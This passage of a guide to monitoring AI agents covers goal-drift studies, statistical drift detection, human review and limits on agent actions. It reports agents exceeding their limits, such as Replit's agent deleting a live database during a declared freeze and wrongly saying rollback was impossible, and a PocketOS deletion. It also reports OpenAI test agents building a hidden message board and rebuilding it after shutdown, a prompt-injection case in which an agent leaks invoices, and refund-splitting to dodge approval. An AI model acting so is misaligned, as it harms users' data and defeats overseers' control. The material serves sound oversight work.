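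Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a deliberate stress test and reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python code. Today's models probably do better than those in the study, since the benchmark score of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. However, four of the models in the study lost about 6 points more on average when they could run code and edit files through a basic harness.

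### Drift from the original goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently while pursuing the wrong goal. To measure this *goal drift*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report*, put four agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's overall goal was to minimise carbon emissions. They instructed it to pursue profit until the fund reached a target, then switch to low-emission stocks and sell the others. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start.

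Agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Agents tended to drift more through inaction than through action, because they failed to sell the old stocks even when they bought the right new ones.

Conversation length did not explain most of this drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift was much lower for nearly all the agents. When they filled that phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift grew with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

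Clear instructions reduced drift when the pressure came from outside. In another experiment, agents with the goal of maximising profit received emails and news articles that argued for lower emissions. When simply told to maximise profit, they had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" lowered the scores significantly.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, all kept to the goal for 30 steps. But several continued the drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Most models recovered in a simulated hospital emergency room, so the effect depends on the task.

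The result matters to a shop that starts long cases with a cheap model and passes difficult ones to a stronger model, because the stronger model may adopt mistakes already in the conversation. Giving the stronger model the customer's original message and freshly checked records would be safer.

Coding agents can also drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), researchers placed comments in the code that argued against a rule in the agent's system prompt. The agents were much more likely to break rules that went against security or privacy than rules that protected security or privacy.

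### Why step-by-step checks pass

In the hardest test by Menon and colleagues, most models invested each new quarter's budget correctly but kept the unwanted stocks they had inherited. A monitor that checked only purchases would have found no error, even though the portfolio violated the instructions.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows the same problem in a simpler experiment. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without its reasoning mode, processed a long list of records and numbered each answer. Partway through each of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to one of the model's numbers. In every run, the numbers were still exactly 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. Each number was one more than the last, so a check that compared neighbouring steps would have passed. Only a comparison with the number of records processed would have revealed the error.

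When an outside program supplied the correct number before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct numbering within two steps. Other reminders had side effects. When the task's rules were repeated before every step, the agent made mistakes in recognising duplicate records in all eight runs. Listing the records already seen reduced those mistakes but made the numbering fail in all 20 runs. A shop should therefore test a reminder before relying on it.

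For the customer who returns twelve items in one conversation, the shop could pause the refund agent after every three items. A program would then use the customer's original message and the order database to work out which items the agent should have refunded and at what price, and compare the result with the agent's records. This would catch a wrong price after at most three items. The program should not rely on the agent's summary of the request, which may already contain the mistake.

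Asking the agent to state its goal requires fewer resources but is less reliable. In Arike and colleagues' study, the agents that drifted most also tended to state the wrong goal. But many of the newer agents that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to carry it out. A second agent can also supervise the first. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes training a supervisor to steer a run back when it drifts.

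Comparing documents part by part also works better than judging their overall similarity. Laban and colleagues wrote programs that split each document into parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and quantities, and compared them one by one. General similarity measures, including ratings by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in the resulting scores.

### Fixed probe tasks

To detect a decline across weeks, the shop can send the same *probe tasks*, which have known answers, through the live service every day with payments simulated. Because the tasks never change, harder requests from customers cannot explain a worse result.

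The shop should compare the results task by task. Suppose the agent completed 1,600 of 2,000 probe tasks last month and 1,570 today. If the two runs had used separate samples of tasks, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. But suppose 60 tasks changed from success to failure and 30 changed from failure to success. If the agent were no worse, each of those 90 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 60 or more going from success to failure would be only about 0.1%.

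This is a version of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether cheaper ways of running a model had made it worse. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of only 0.3 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B's score. Harmless changes to a smaller model's setup, such as rerunning it or moving it to different hardware, changed the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. Improvements and losses roughly balanced, so the number of changed results is, on its own, a poor sign that a model has got worse.

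Tasks that always succeed or always fail lengthen a test without helping to detect a small decline. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all ten trial runs. Removing these questions almost halved the test, and the remaining questions accounted for 86% and 89% of the changed results in two later comparisons. The shop should still keep a few easy tasks, since a serious fault could break those too. It will also need to run each task several times, as in a perturbation test.

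### The cumulative-sum test

Fixed tasks leave out new products and new kinds of request, so the shop should also grade real runs and track their failure rate. A monthly average reacts slowly, but the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, updates after every graded run. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Factories now use it to monitor production lines, and hospitals use it to monitor surgeons.

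The shop chooses its normal failure rate, say 1%, and a worse rate that it wants to detect, say 2%. It keeps a running score, which starts at zero and changes after each run according to how much more or less likely the result would be at the worse rate:

- A failure is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it adds ln 2, or about 0.693.
- A success is slightly less likely (98% instead of 99%), so it adds ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), which means subtracting about 0.010.

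The score can't fall below zero. Otherwise, a long good period could push it so low that a later decline would go unnoticed. If the shop sets the alarm level at 5, an alarm requires at least eight failures, because seven in quick succession would add only 4.85.

At a failure rate of 1%, the score tends to fall and usually stays near zero. At 2%, it rises by about 0.0039 per run on average and triggers the alarm after about 1,100 graded runs. This is sooner than the almost 1,300 runs given by dividing the alarm level of 5 by 0.0039, because the floor at zero cancels some of the early falls. If the failure rate stays at 1%, chance triggers a false alarm about once in 58,000 runs.

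The table gives approximate averages for three alarm levels. The times assume that the shop grades all 3,000 of its weekly refunds.

| Alarm level | Delay after the failure rate doubles | Interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 580 runs (1.4 days) | 6,800 runs (16 days) |
| 5 | 1,100 runs (2.5 days) | 58,000 runs (19 weeks) |
| 7 | 1,600 runs (3.7 days) | 440,000 runs (almost 3 years) |

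Raising the alarm level by one point almost triples the interval between false alarms but adds only about 255 runs to the delay. But if staff could grade only 100 runs a week, an alarm at level 5 would take about 11 weeks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that CUSUM approaches the shortest delay any test can achieve at a given rate of false alarms. The shop can therefore speed up detection more by grading more runs a week than by looking for a better test.

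One way to detect a decline sooner is to combine a few human grades with many from a model, using the human grades to correct the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that this significantly shortened the average time to an alarm on question-answering tasks.

A smaller decline takes much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises from 1% to only 1.2%, the score still tends to fall, and an alarm takes about 12,000 runs. The shop could run a second score designed for smaller changes, but that would also be slow. The shop should not keep recalculating its normal failure rate from recent weeks, because a gradual decline would then be counted as normal.

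The estimate of the normal rate also has to be accurate. If the true rate is 1.2% and the shop has set it at 1%, false alarms will come about every 12,000 runs instead of every 58,000. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 graded runs.

All these figures assume that runs are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitoring may need to account for how each result depends on earlier ones. For example, if a customer tries the same failing refund eight times, that single order will push the score past 5. The shop can avoid this by counting each order once.

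### When the agent has not changed

A change in grading can look like a decline. Suppose the shop updates the AI model that grades its runs, and the new version wrongly fails 1 good run in 100. The measured failure rate rises from 1% to about 2%, which is the change the test is meant to detect. A more lenient grader could hide a real decline. The shop should keep a fixed set of old runs and regrade them with each new grader before it replaces the old one.

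A change in the mix of tasks can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of gift-card orders in December. If the refund agent fails on 10% of these orders and 0.5% of others, the overall failure rate rises from about 1% to 2% when their share rises from 5% to 16%.

Hospitals have this problem when a surgeon begins to treat sicker patients. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a solution, which is to estimate each patient's risk and adjust the score accordingly. For an order with a normal failure rate of π, a test designed to detect a doubling of the odds of failure would use these changes:

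- A failure adds ln 2 − ln(1 + π).
- A success subtracts ln(1 + π).

A success on a gift-card order then subtracts 0.095, about 19 times as much as a success on an ordinary order. A failure adds 0.598 instead of 0.688, because failures on gift-card orders are less surprising. An increase in gift-card orders no longer raises the score unless the agent also gets worse at handling them. In simulations, Steiner and Woodall (*Debate*, 2016) found that a risk-adjusted CUSUM detected changes in surgical results better than another widely used chart.

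The adjusted rate shows only whether the agent has got worse at the same work. Customers in December still receive twice as many wrong refunds, so the shop should track the unadjusted rate too.

### A fault in 0.8% of requests

The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic has not published how much the error lowered the success rate. If the rate fell from 80% to 40% on the affected requests and stayed at 80% on the rest, the average would fall by 0.8% of 40 points, or 0.32 points, to 79.68%.

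A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each of two groups to detect a difference. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. A team would need about 245,000 graded runs from before the fault and another 245,000 from after it to detect the fall in the average. It would need about 20 graded runs from the affected slice and 20 from the rest of the traffic to detect the difference between them.

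If the team grades runs at random, it will need about 2,500 to get 20 from the affected slice. That is far fewer than the 490,000 needed to see the fault in the average, and grading an equal number from each type of server would reduce the 2,500 further. The advantage grows as slices get smaller, because halving the slice quadruples the 490,000 but only doubles the 2,500.

The 20 runs should come from different users, because 20 messages from one conversation might reveal more about that conversation than about the server.

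### Searching for an unknown slice

The calculation assumed the team knew which slice to examine. In practice, the team might have to compare servers, software versions, countries, customers, kinds of task and combinations of these. At a 5% significance level, 1,000 comparisons would produce about 50 false alarms if nothing were wrong.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 1,000 slices, each test uses a level of 0.005% instead of 5%. The table shows approximately how much harder this makes it to detect a fall in success rate from 80% to 40% in a slice that contains 0.8% of requests.

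| Slices compared | False alarms without correction | Runs needed from the affected slice with correction | Random sample needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 1 | 37 | 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 7,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 | 12,400 |

Searching 1,000 slices for a large fault takes only three times as many runs as checking the faulty slice alone. Detecting a smaller fault takes far more runs. If success in the faulty slice fell from 80% to 75%, the team would need about 3,300 runs from that slice, or a random sample of over 400,000. Retesting every slice daily adds more comparisons, and so more false alarms.

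The search also works only for properties that the logs record, such as which server handled each refund.

A team can look for both broad and narrow faults in the same data. Kübler and colleagues combine a pooled test, which treats all benchmarks as one large set and is better at detecting a decline that affects everything, with a "max drop" test of the benchmark that got worse by the most, which is better when only one benchmark is affected. Because the max drop test picks the worst result from several benchmarks, it uses simulation to find how large that drop would be by chance.

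One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.11 points lower overall than the original, and the pooled test gave a 21% probability of a drop at least that large by chance. The max drop test, which looks at the worst single benchmark, gave a probability of 1.4%. However, accepting an alarm from any of several tests increases the risk of false alarms. Kübler and colleagues use three tests, each at a 5% level, which could produce a false alarm up to 15% of the time.

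The shop can avoid much of this by starting with the ways its system is likely to break. It might routinely compare server types, software versions and payment providers, and check each one after every update. For a wider search, it can use one week's runs to find suspicious slices and the next week's to test them. If 50 of 1,000 slices look bad by chance in the first week, testing those 50 on new runs at a 0.1% significance level would produce 0.05 false alarms on average.

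### User reports as a detector

Users found Anthropic's quality problems in 2025 and 2026 before its tests did, partly because users cover every slice of the traffic, including combinations nobody has thought to test. They can also remember how the agent performed last week. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic said it would have more of its own staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

Complaints are a weak signal when failures are spread evenly. Suppose one in ten customers with a wrong refund complains, and the shop also receives 20 unrelated complaints a week. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% of 3,000 weekly refunds, the 30 extra wrong refunds will add only three complaints. The weekly total will rise from 23 to 26 on average, but it ordinarily varies by about five in either direction. The shop would need almost five months of complaint counts for an 80% chance of detecting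 the rise, compared with two and a half days for the CUSUM test on graded runs.

The same 30 failures are much easier to notice if they all involve one bank. Suppose 1% of customers use that bank and none of their refunds arrive. The shop would get about three complaints a week from that bank's customers, instead of the usual one every five weeks. Three or more in one week would occur by chance only about once in 900 weeks. But multiple comparisons are a problem here too. If the shop watches 100 banks of this size, one of them will reach three complaints by chance about every nine weeks.

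This calculation works only if the shop knows each customer's bank. A complaint form for an agent should therefore attach the run's record automatically, including the time, server and software version. Customers rarely know these details, and a complaint that the agent "seems worse" is hard to use without them.

User reports also come late, since people must first notice a problem, decide that it isn't their own mistake and then report it. Even so, Anthropic concluded in 2025 that it needed a continuous signal from users as well as better evaluations. A company can interpret such a signal only if it keeps collecting complaints in the same way. If it moves its complaint button somewhere more visible, complaints may rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

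## Dividing human review and limiting damage

Monitors, trend tests and complaints can all help people discover a failure sooner, but how much damage this prevents depends on the failure. A shop that discovers overpaid refunds a week earlier avoids a week of losses, but if its agent deletes the order database, finding out within seconds doesn't restore the data.

### Estimating the damage before discovery

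A simple formula gives the expected damage before a failure is discovered:

expected damage ≈ failure rate × runs per day × harm per failure × detection delay in days

The shop handles about 430 refunds a day. Suppose the refund agent overpays by $50 on 1 refund in 100. The shop loses about $6,000 if it takes 28 days to notice, or about $1,500 if it takes 7 days.

Suppose instead that each run has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the order database, which would cost the shop $500,000. The formula again gives about $6,000 for 28 days. Over a year, either failure would cost $78,000 on average.

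The shop would lose close to that average, roughly $78,000, to overpayments every year. The average is misleading for the deletion, because in a given year the shop has an 86% chance of losing nothing and a 14% chance of losing $500,000 or more. A shop with $200,000 in savings could absorb the overpayments, but a single deletion might force it to close. Rabanser and colleagues note that safety-critical industries assess the probability and consequences of a failure separately for this reason, and may tolerate frequent harmless failures more readily than a rare catastrophic one.

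Faster detection hardly helps with the deletion, because unless a test or a near miss reveals the fault first, the shop has nothing to detect until the database is gone. The shop can reduce the expected loss only by making a deletion less likely or less damaging.

The formula also holds only for a constant failure rate, so it needs adjusting for gradual failures. Suppose the share of overpaid refunds rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The extra overpayments will cost about $1,200 in the first four weeks and $4,800 in the first eight, so doubling the delay quadruples the loss.

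### Dividing review between flagged and unflagged runs

Reviewers who read only flagged runs learn the monitor's precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, they also need to read a random sample of unflagged runs.

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs and the monitor flags 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 60 failures. They also read 2,000 of the other 99,000 runs, chosen at random, and find none. By the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean about 149 missed failures. The monitor's recall could therefore be as low as 60 ÷ (60 + 149), or 29%.

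If the reviewers had found one failure among the 2,000, it would have stood for 49.5 failures, because they read only one unflagged run in 49.5. The estimated total would be 109.5 failures, and the estimated recall 55%. The general formula applies the same weighting to any number of groups:

estimated failures = Σ (N ÷ n) × f

For each group, N is the number of runs, n is the number reviewed and f is the number of failures found. The result is an estimate of the total number of failures. Dividing it by the total number of runs gives the failure rate, and dividing the number of failures in flagged runs by it gives the recall. The shop can use as many groups as it likes. For example, it could put expensive refunds in their own group and review a larger share of them. The method works as long as the shop samples at random within each group and leaves no group out.

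The best way to divide reviewers' time depends on the purpose of the review. Neyman allocation, a standard result, gives the most precise estimate of the total number of failures. It makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of runs in the group and p is its failure rate. If the monitor had missed 50 failures, 3,000 reviews would be split into about 290 flagged runs and 2,710 unflagged ones. With that split, reviewers would find only about 19 failures, compared with about 61 if they read every flagged run and 2,000 others. A shop that wants to correct wrong refunds should therefore read the flagged runs first and set aside a fixed number of reviews for the random sample.

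The random sample becomes more useful as reviewers add to it from each batch. To show a recall of at least 90% from one batch, they would have to check about 35,000 unflagged runs, more than a third of the batch's unflagged runs, and find no failures. But if they sample 2,000 unflagged runs from each of ten similar batches and find no failures, the upper limit falls to about 15 missed failures per batch, and the recall is at least 80%. Combining the samples works only if neither the agent nor the monitor changes across the ten batches.

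These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. Reviewers may miss some of the same failures that a monitor misses. If they recognised every flagged failure but only a quarter of the unflagged ones, the recall in the first example could be as low as 9%.

### How well people catch agents' errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

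In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

People were more careful after an obvious failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task between the visible failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

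A better display of an agent's work does not necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test, an agent ordering a pizza for a participant logged that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, although the basket contained only two.

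People do worse still when they approve many actions one after another. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more closely because there are fewer of them, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

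A high approval rate does not show that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these, and uninformative prompts to 31.

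The shop can measure its reviewers' attention by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers deliberately wrong proposals and blocking those actions whatever the reviewers decide. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted refunds, their true catch rate is probably between 51% and 91%. Telling them about each miss immediately might help keep them alert, though there is little evidence for this.

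### When an action should wait for approval

Partnership on AI suggests deciding how closely to control an agent based on the stakes of its actions, how reversible those actions are, and what the agent's design lets it do. High-stakes actions include handling sensitive financial data and altering critical code, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes. Sent messages, payments and deletions count as irreversible. An agent that chooses its own tools or remembers earlier sessions needs more control than one that follows a fixed procedure.

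The shop could combine stakes and reversibility as follows:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Adding a note to an order: no approval | Refunding $20: automatic check before payment |
| High stakes | Pausing sales of a product: act at once and alert a person | Refunding $2,000 or deleting customer records: a person approves first |

What a person sees before approving an agent's request matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions in total about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

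| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Extra information produced most of the improvement. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers unusually suspicious. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably catch a smaller share of them.

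Approval saves more than it costs when the harm it prevents exceeds the reviewer's time. The break-even point is:

harm per failure = cost of one review ÷ (failure rate × share of failures the reviewer catches)

Suppose 1 refund in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer earns $30 an hour. At 33 seconds per decision, each review costs about 28 cents. If the reviewer catches 76% of failures, as the volunteers did with the best display, requiring approval is worthwhile when a failure would cost more than about $365. If fatigue reduces the catch rate to 5%, that threshold rises to about $5,500. The calculation leaves out the cost of refusing good refunds and making customers wait. It also relies on averages, so the shop should still require approval for any action that could put it out of business, even if the expected saving is small.

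A reviewer would need about 28 hours to approve all 3,000 weekly refunds, and a customer who writes at night would have to wait until morning. Approving only the largest 60 would take 33 minutes and tire the reviewer much less.

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Similarly, the refund agent could avoid a $2,000 approval threshold by paying $200 ten times, so the shop needs a limit on the total refunded for each order as well as on each payment.

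### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent still had the access it needed to delete the data, and even instant detection would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

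The loss was temporary. The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". The stored earlier version limited the damage, but the loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

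A delay before an action becomes final can also give people time to reverse it. In April 2026 the cloud provider Railway restored a database that an AI agent had deleted from the company PocketOS, although early messages had suggested that recovery was impossible. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway then extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. With such a delay, someone who notices a deletion in time can still undo it, but a shop that closes for a three-day weekend could lose its data.

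The refund agent could get similar protection by queuing refunds and paying them together at the end of the day. The monitor would then have several hours to find double payments, and most customers would hardly notice the delay.

Some losses appear to be permanent. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. A separate copy that the agent could not reach would have protected the season, but a faster alarm would not have.

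### Keeping records that people can search later

When a team discovers a new type of failure, it needs to know how often the failure happened before. Anthropic and OpenAI could run their retrospective searches only because they had kept their transcripts.

Huo and colleagues say that each step of a trajectory should record the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took and what it observed afterwards. A team will also need the versions of the model, instructions and tools, the permissions in force, and any monitor scores and human approvals. It needs the versions to tell when a fault began, and the scores of unflagged runs to work out whether a lower alarm threshold would have caught the failure.

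Reviewing only an agent's final output is not enough to catch its failures. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by chance the result was close enough to pass the test. Researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

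Complete records can also be hard to read. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend a standard, searchable format, such as the one the OpenTelemetry project is developing. Many teams lack such records because common agent software does not consistently produce what monitoring requires, according to Partnership on AI's report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*.

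Suppose the shop learns in June that its agent refunds the delivery charge twice when a customer returns an order in two parcels. A program could search the past year's 156,000 runs for orders with two return parcels and two delivery refunds. Staff would read the matches and a random sample of the other two-parcel orders, to estimate how many cases the search missed. The earliest match would suggest when the failure began.

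The search can go back only as far as the records do. A company that deleted its records after 90 days would still have had evidence of the false police tip, which Anthropic discovered after 72 days, but not of Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident, which went undetected for about seven months. Storage is rarely an obstacle for a small business. Even at 100,000 tokens per run, a year of refund records would take up only about 60 gigabytes.

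Privacy is a more serious constraint. The shop's records contain names, addresses and complaints, and sometimes details of an illness or a divorce that a customer mentioned to explain a return. If the shop keeps these records longer, any theft or misuse of them would expose more people. The EU's data protection law also forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

Respecting users' choices about their data can leave gaps in the evidence. When Anthropic compared the harm in Claude Code sessions with and without manual approval, it used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data, so a failure confined to other accounts would not have appeared.

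The shop could keep full conversations for 90 days, then delete the messages and retain the tool calls, amounts and software versions under a random customer number. The remaining records would still show double payments from last year, but not whether the agent had promised refunds that it never tried to send, because those promises were in the deleted messages. Keeping a small random sample of full conversations for longer, with restricted access, would let the shop answer some questions it had not anticipated.

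A business that buys its agent from another company may not control the records. Passi and Singh advise such businesses to require access to logs, fixed retention periods and the right to an independent audit before they adopt the agent.

### Detection or limits

People who study these failures disagree about where to put the most effort. Partnership on AI gives priority to detecting failures while the agent is working, and *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that companies are not building the necessary infrastructure fast enough. Others put more weight on what an agent is allowed to do and who can stop it. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) makes this case using OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

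The best argument for detection is that nobody can write a limit for every failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so they cannot list every possible sequence of actions. Agents can also do harm without crossing a boundary. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace. For the refund agent, a correct $60 refund and a mistaken $80 refund are both well below any sensible limit, so the mistake can be found only by checking the refund against the order.

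Limits also make an agent less useful. If the shop required approval for every refund, it would have little reason to use an agent. Monitoring lets the agent work freely until something looks wrong. But Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

Singh's argument is based on warnings that people saw but did not act on effectively. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's security staff noticed that agents in separate test runs were using a shared software service as a message board. They advised that the tests did not need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline, fixed a vulnerability and tightened access. The people leading that response did not know about the message board, and the agents set up another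 message board after the tests resumed.

More alarms might not have helped, because different teams saw different parts of the problem and nobody combined their findings. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to review findings from both research and security staff before tests restart. The safety team could refuse to let them restart and would have to record its reasons. Singh also holds companies responsible for enforcing limits on an agent even when they could not have predicted its exact actions.

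The same incident offers some support for detection. Singh reports OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running during the tests. OpenAI also designed and tested it knowing what had happened, so the result may overstate how well it would have worked at the time. Judging by the earlier warnings, staff might also have received the alert and let the tests continue.

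The disagreement is partly about different kinds of failure. Limits work better when a developer can name the dangerous action in advance and the harm is immediate, as with deleting a database, while detection works better when the agent performs a permitted action wrongly. Each also depends on the other. Anthropic thought its test machines had no internet access, and better monitoring could have revealed that this limit did not exist. An alarm prevents further harm only if a person or system then stops the agent.

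The delay in the damage formula should therefore run until the agent stops, not just until the alarm sounds. Suppose the shop's monitor detects a rise in overpayments at 6 pm on Friday, but only the manager can switch off the agent, and she returns at 9 am on Monday. The agent will handle about 1,100 more refunds in the meantime. The shop could authorize weekend staff to pause the agent, or set the alarm to hold all payments automatically until Monday. Some customers would then wait two or three days for their money, but the shop would stop overpaying on Friday evening.
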